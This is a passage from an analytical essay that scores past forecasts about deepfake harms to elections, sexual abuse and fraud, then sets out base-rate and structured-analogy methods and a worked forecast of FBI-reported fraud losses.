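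The essay's forecast about politics has been accurate so far. It mentions fears of a faked bribe just before an election and a faked announcement of a missile strike, and nobody has shown that a deepfake of either sort had the feared consequences. The essay's explanation is now less convincing. It relied partly on fakes having visible flaws, but Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed on Science Friday that fake images and voices had become basically indistinguishable from real ones. The essay also said that people had learned to judge a picture by its source, which they can still do as fakes improve.

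The forecast was wrong about sexual fakes. After a public outcry led Reddit to ban its deepfake pornography forum, the essay suggested that such outcries would make people more aware and so might limit the harm. People became more aware, but the number of victims still grew. Awareness does little for a woman whose classmates already know the picture is fake, and it may even have helped to advertise the tools.

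The essay doesn't discuss fraud, so only its general claim applies. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) describes a YouTube livestream in which a fake Musk promised to double people's cryptocurrency. The scammers collected more than $50,000 in two hours. Fortune (2024) reports on a South Korean woman who lost about the same amount to a man posing as Musk. She was doubtful at first, but he sent her photographs of his supposed ID and talked to her on video calls. Her case counts against the idea that awareness is enough. Neither the essay nor the warnings it responds to gave a figure for losses, so nobody can say whether fraud has been worse than predicted, and the forecast is best left unscored.

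Another popular argument based on Photoshop has the same limitation. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) asks why, if fake media could swing elections, intelligence agencies hadn't already used Photoshop to do it. This is a good argument about governments, which could always afford skilled forgers, but it doesn't apply to a schoolboy who couldn't. An earlier tool's record is most informative about people for whom AI has barely changed the cost of forgery.

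### An argument from May 2020

Two opposing forecasts from the same month allow a more direct comparison. In *Deepfakes – Primer and Forecast*, written for a NATO research centre, Hwang predicted that simple fakes such as face swaps would become less of a threat as they spread. His reasoning was that a popular tool for making deepfakes leaves many examples online, which researchers can use to train detection software. He was more worried about a few custom-made fakes that a government might hold back until a critical moment.

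Chesney, Citron and Farid replied that deepfakes were already doing serious harm, mostly to women. They doubted that detection would defeat deepfakes, because defending against spam and computer viruses had proved hard for decades. They expected harm from sexual fakes, misinformation and fraud to come "fast and furious", and thought the worst effects on the large platforms were still ahead.

They were right about sexual fakes, and Grok's flood of pictures on X in January 2026 is close to what they described. Farid has since explained one reason why filtering is difficult. Platforms can recognise a known abuse image when someone reposts it, but he told Scientific American that anyone can now make 100 new ones in 30 seconds. This doesn't directly refute Hwang, who was writing about software that recognises a generator's style, not software that matches known images. Better detection wouldn't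 have helped much on X, though, since everyone knew that Grok had made the pictures.

Chesney and colleagues also correctly predicted fraud, although they didn't say how much. Hwang was more accurate about politics. His opponents argued that because cheap fakes had worked well, more believable fakes should do wider and deeper damage. They thought people are especially inclined to trust what they see and hear. The experiments in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) suggest otherwise, since text and audio deceived people about as well as video did.

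Hwang's warning about custom-made government fakes has not been clearly confirmed, but this isn't strong evidence against him because a successful fake might be hard to detect. He wrongly expected the need for large amounts of data to limit whom people could fake. A single photograph is now often enough. But nearly six years before *Science* published a warning about AI swarms, he also suggested that swarms of false identities might come to matter more than deepfakes.

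Hwang was writing about disinformation, so it would be unfair to fault him for every kind of harm he left out. But it is a mistake to treat a forecast about propaganda as a forecast about deepfakes in general.

### Do the forecasts lean towards alarm?

Unlike project plans, which are reliably optimistic, forecasts about deepfakes don't all err in the same direction. Bego and the Metaculus crowd expected too much political trouble, while R Street expected too little sexual abuse. Taking the same percentage off every forecast would have improved the political ones and made the others worse. The sample is also tiny and consists of forecasts that people remembered or a website happened to keep, so it can't show how large any correction should be, even for politics.

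One early forecast about sexual fakes was very accurate. In 2020 the victims' advocate Adam Dodge told Knowable Magazine that people who weren't celebrities would increasingly become targets. Most deepfakes were still celebrity pornography, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected more of the same. Dodge worked with survivors of abuse and may have been thinking about the kinds of people who had hurt them.

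South Seattle Emerald's *The Real Danger of Deepfakes* (November 2025) said that the biggest harms were sexual fakes and scams, and that deepfakes weren't reshaping elections as many had predicted. Anyone who had forecast each harm separately would have had a better chance of predicting this.

### Can experts use analogies better?

Most arguments from Photoshop start with a conclusion and then find a past case that supports it. The structured analogies method makes this harder. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each one is to the new case, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. A separate administrator then derives the forecast from their answers.

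In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

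The rise from 32% to 46% is the best evidence for the method, although more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% figure needs more caution because relevant experience was not randomly assigned, so the experts who had it may have been better forecasters for other reasons.

The method may not work as well for synthetic media. Harm from a technology is harder to observe than the decision that usually ends a conflict, and there are far fewer earlier tools than past conflicts to use for comparison. No one alive has direct experience of the fake photographs of 1871, but many people have fought spam, edited pictures for a newspaper or investigated telephone fraud. Their analogies may be more useful than a historian's or a programmer's.

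Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested forecasting methods on a subject other than conflict in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They asked 55 people with some expertise to predict whether a space mission would achieve its aims. The mission had already taken place, so they disguised it to stop anyone recognising it and remembering the result. A simplified form of structured analogies produced more accurate forecasts than unaided judgement, and people who pooled their analogies in groups were more accurate still. Green and Armstrong had found that working together didn't help, and because the newer study covered only one mission, it is hard to say which result would apply to synthetic media.

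For a question about fraud, an administrator might ask several investigators for analogies. Suppose one investigator lists bulk email, which she rates 4 out of 10 for similarity, and the Japanese "It's me" calls, which she rates 8. She reports that losses from the calls fell after banks tightened their controls, then rose again when the gangs changed their methods. If the rule is to follow the closest analogy, the administrator records a forecast of temporary falls rather than steady growth, whatever the investigator expects. The investigator already knows how both cases turned out, so she could still choose ratings that give the answer she wants, but she would have to put them in writing, where her colleagues could question them.

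### A forecast from eight cases

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely it is that a deepfake will decide a national election, and counts only cases where somebody has shown that a fake did so. None of the eight earlier technologies has produced such a case. Laplace's rule gives

(0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 1/10, or 10%.

That 10% comes entirely from the imaginary success that the rule adds. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5/9, or about 6%. When an event has never happened, the data can't show which rule is better.

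The data can suggest how high the true rate might be. If each technology had a probability *q* of producing the event, the chance that none of the eight would produce it would be (1 − *q*)⁸. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 31%, so eight cases without the event are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, the 95% upper bound.

The eight cases aren't independent, although that calculation assumes they are. Darkroom compositing, press composites, state retouching and digital retouching are versions of one craft. Newspapers that had learned to condemn faked photographs in the 1890s already had a rule to apply when Photoshop arrived. If a strong press norm protected elections from one of these tools, it probably protected them from the next one too, so the second case adds less evidence than an independent one would.

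Statisticians have a standard formula for this situation when all the cases are equally related:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the actual number and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. If *r* is 0, eight cases count as eight. If it is 0.24, they count as only about three. Laplace's rule with no successes in three cases gives 1/5, or 20%, and the upper bound rises from 31% to 63%. Nobody can measure *r* from eight cases, so 0.24 is only an illustration, but even a modest correlation makes the record much less reassuring.

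The forecaster must also adjust for how AI differs from the older tools. The usual method is to convert the probability to odds and multiply. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the forecaster thinks AI doubles the odds, they become 2 to 9, and the probability becomes 2/11, or about 18%. Repeated doubling can never push the probability past 100%.

The factor of two is a judgement. Estimating it from data would require comparing many technologies that made convincing fakes almost free with many that didn't, and there are very few of the first kind. Someone who thinks that reaching voters is the main expense might multiply the odds by only 1.1, which gives 11%. Someone who expects AI agents to also find the audience might multiply them by five, which gives 36%. Better adaptation could justify a factor below one. Writing the factor down lets other people see where they disagree, though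 it doesn't make the factor more accurate.

If the starting estimate is 20% instead of 10%, doubling the odds gives 33%. The answer therefore depends at least as much on how closely related the cases are as on how different AI is, although people argue far more about how different AI is.

These percentages also need a time period, because the eight technologies have been in use for very different lengths of time. If the 10% covers 30 years, it works out to about 0.35% a year, which is a much lower risk than 10% by the next election.

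A better class is now becoming available, because elections in which deepfakes circulated can themselves serve as cases. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 60 of them and nobody has shown that a fake decided any. Laplace's rule gives 1/62, or 1.6%, for the next one. But for the next 60 elections together, the same reasoning gives about a 50% chance that a fake will decide at least one of them. "This election will probably be fine" and "it will probably never happen" are separate forecasts, and the first is much safer. (The second figure again depends heavily on the imaginary success. It is also too high as a forecast of a proven case, because an effect large enough to change a close result can still be too small for most studies to detect.)

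### A procedure for making a forecast

Forecasting tournaments provide some further evidence for starting with a base rate and then adjusting it. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) reports that trained participants tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, and that using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. In an earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, forecasts that simply extended existing trends were more accurate than those of all the human experts.

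The steps below apply this to American fraud losses. The probabilities are rough, but anyone will be able to check the answer.

1. **Define a harm that someone can check.** Will the losses that people report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2028 be at least double the $20.9 billion reported for 2025? The answer won't show how much AI contributed, but a question about AI's share would depend on victims noticing that a scammer had used it.

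2. **Choose a class for that harm.** Photoshop's record is nearly useless here. Bulk email and robocalls are closer, but the best class is probably earlier three-year periods in the same series of reports, because the FBI measured them in the same way. The forecaster should write down the choice, with reasons, before counting anything.

3. **Record the outcomes, including the awkward ones.** Reported losses grew 3.0-fold from 2020 to 2023, 2.4-fold from 2021 to 2024 and 2.0-fold from 2022 to 2025. They at least doubled every time, so Laplace's rule gives 4/5, or 80%. But the periods overlap, so they are far from independent, and the growth slowed each time. If losses keep rising by 26% a year, as they did in 2025, they will almost exactly double by 2028. A starting estimate of around 50% is therefore more sensible than 80%.

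4. **Adjust for costs and adaptation.** AI lets scammers hold more conversations for less money, which is a reason to go up. It has done less to help them receive and hide what they steal, and losses in Singapore fell after banks, police and telephone companies acted together, which is a reason to go down. A forecaster who finds the second consideration slightly stronger might multiply the odds by two-thirds, which takes the estimate from 50% to 40%. Someone who thinks that American banks will be slow to act could reasonably go up instead.

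5. **State what would change the estimate.** The total for 2026 will be the first real test. If losses rose by only 15% that year, they would have to rise by about 32% in each of the next two years to double by 2028, and the estimate should fall well below 40%. If they rose by 35%, about 22% a year would be enough, and it should go up. A law that made American banks reimburse victims would be a reason to lower it. If the FBI changed what it counts, the forecaster would have to rewrite the question or withdraw it.

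When the 2028 figures come out, anyone can score the forecast with Metaculus's formula. If the forecaster kept the probability at 40% throughout, the score will be −32 if losses have doubled and +26 if they haven't. One score will be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, but a few dozen, kept separately for fraud, sexual fakes and politics, would start to show which harms the forecaster tends to overestimate.
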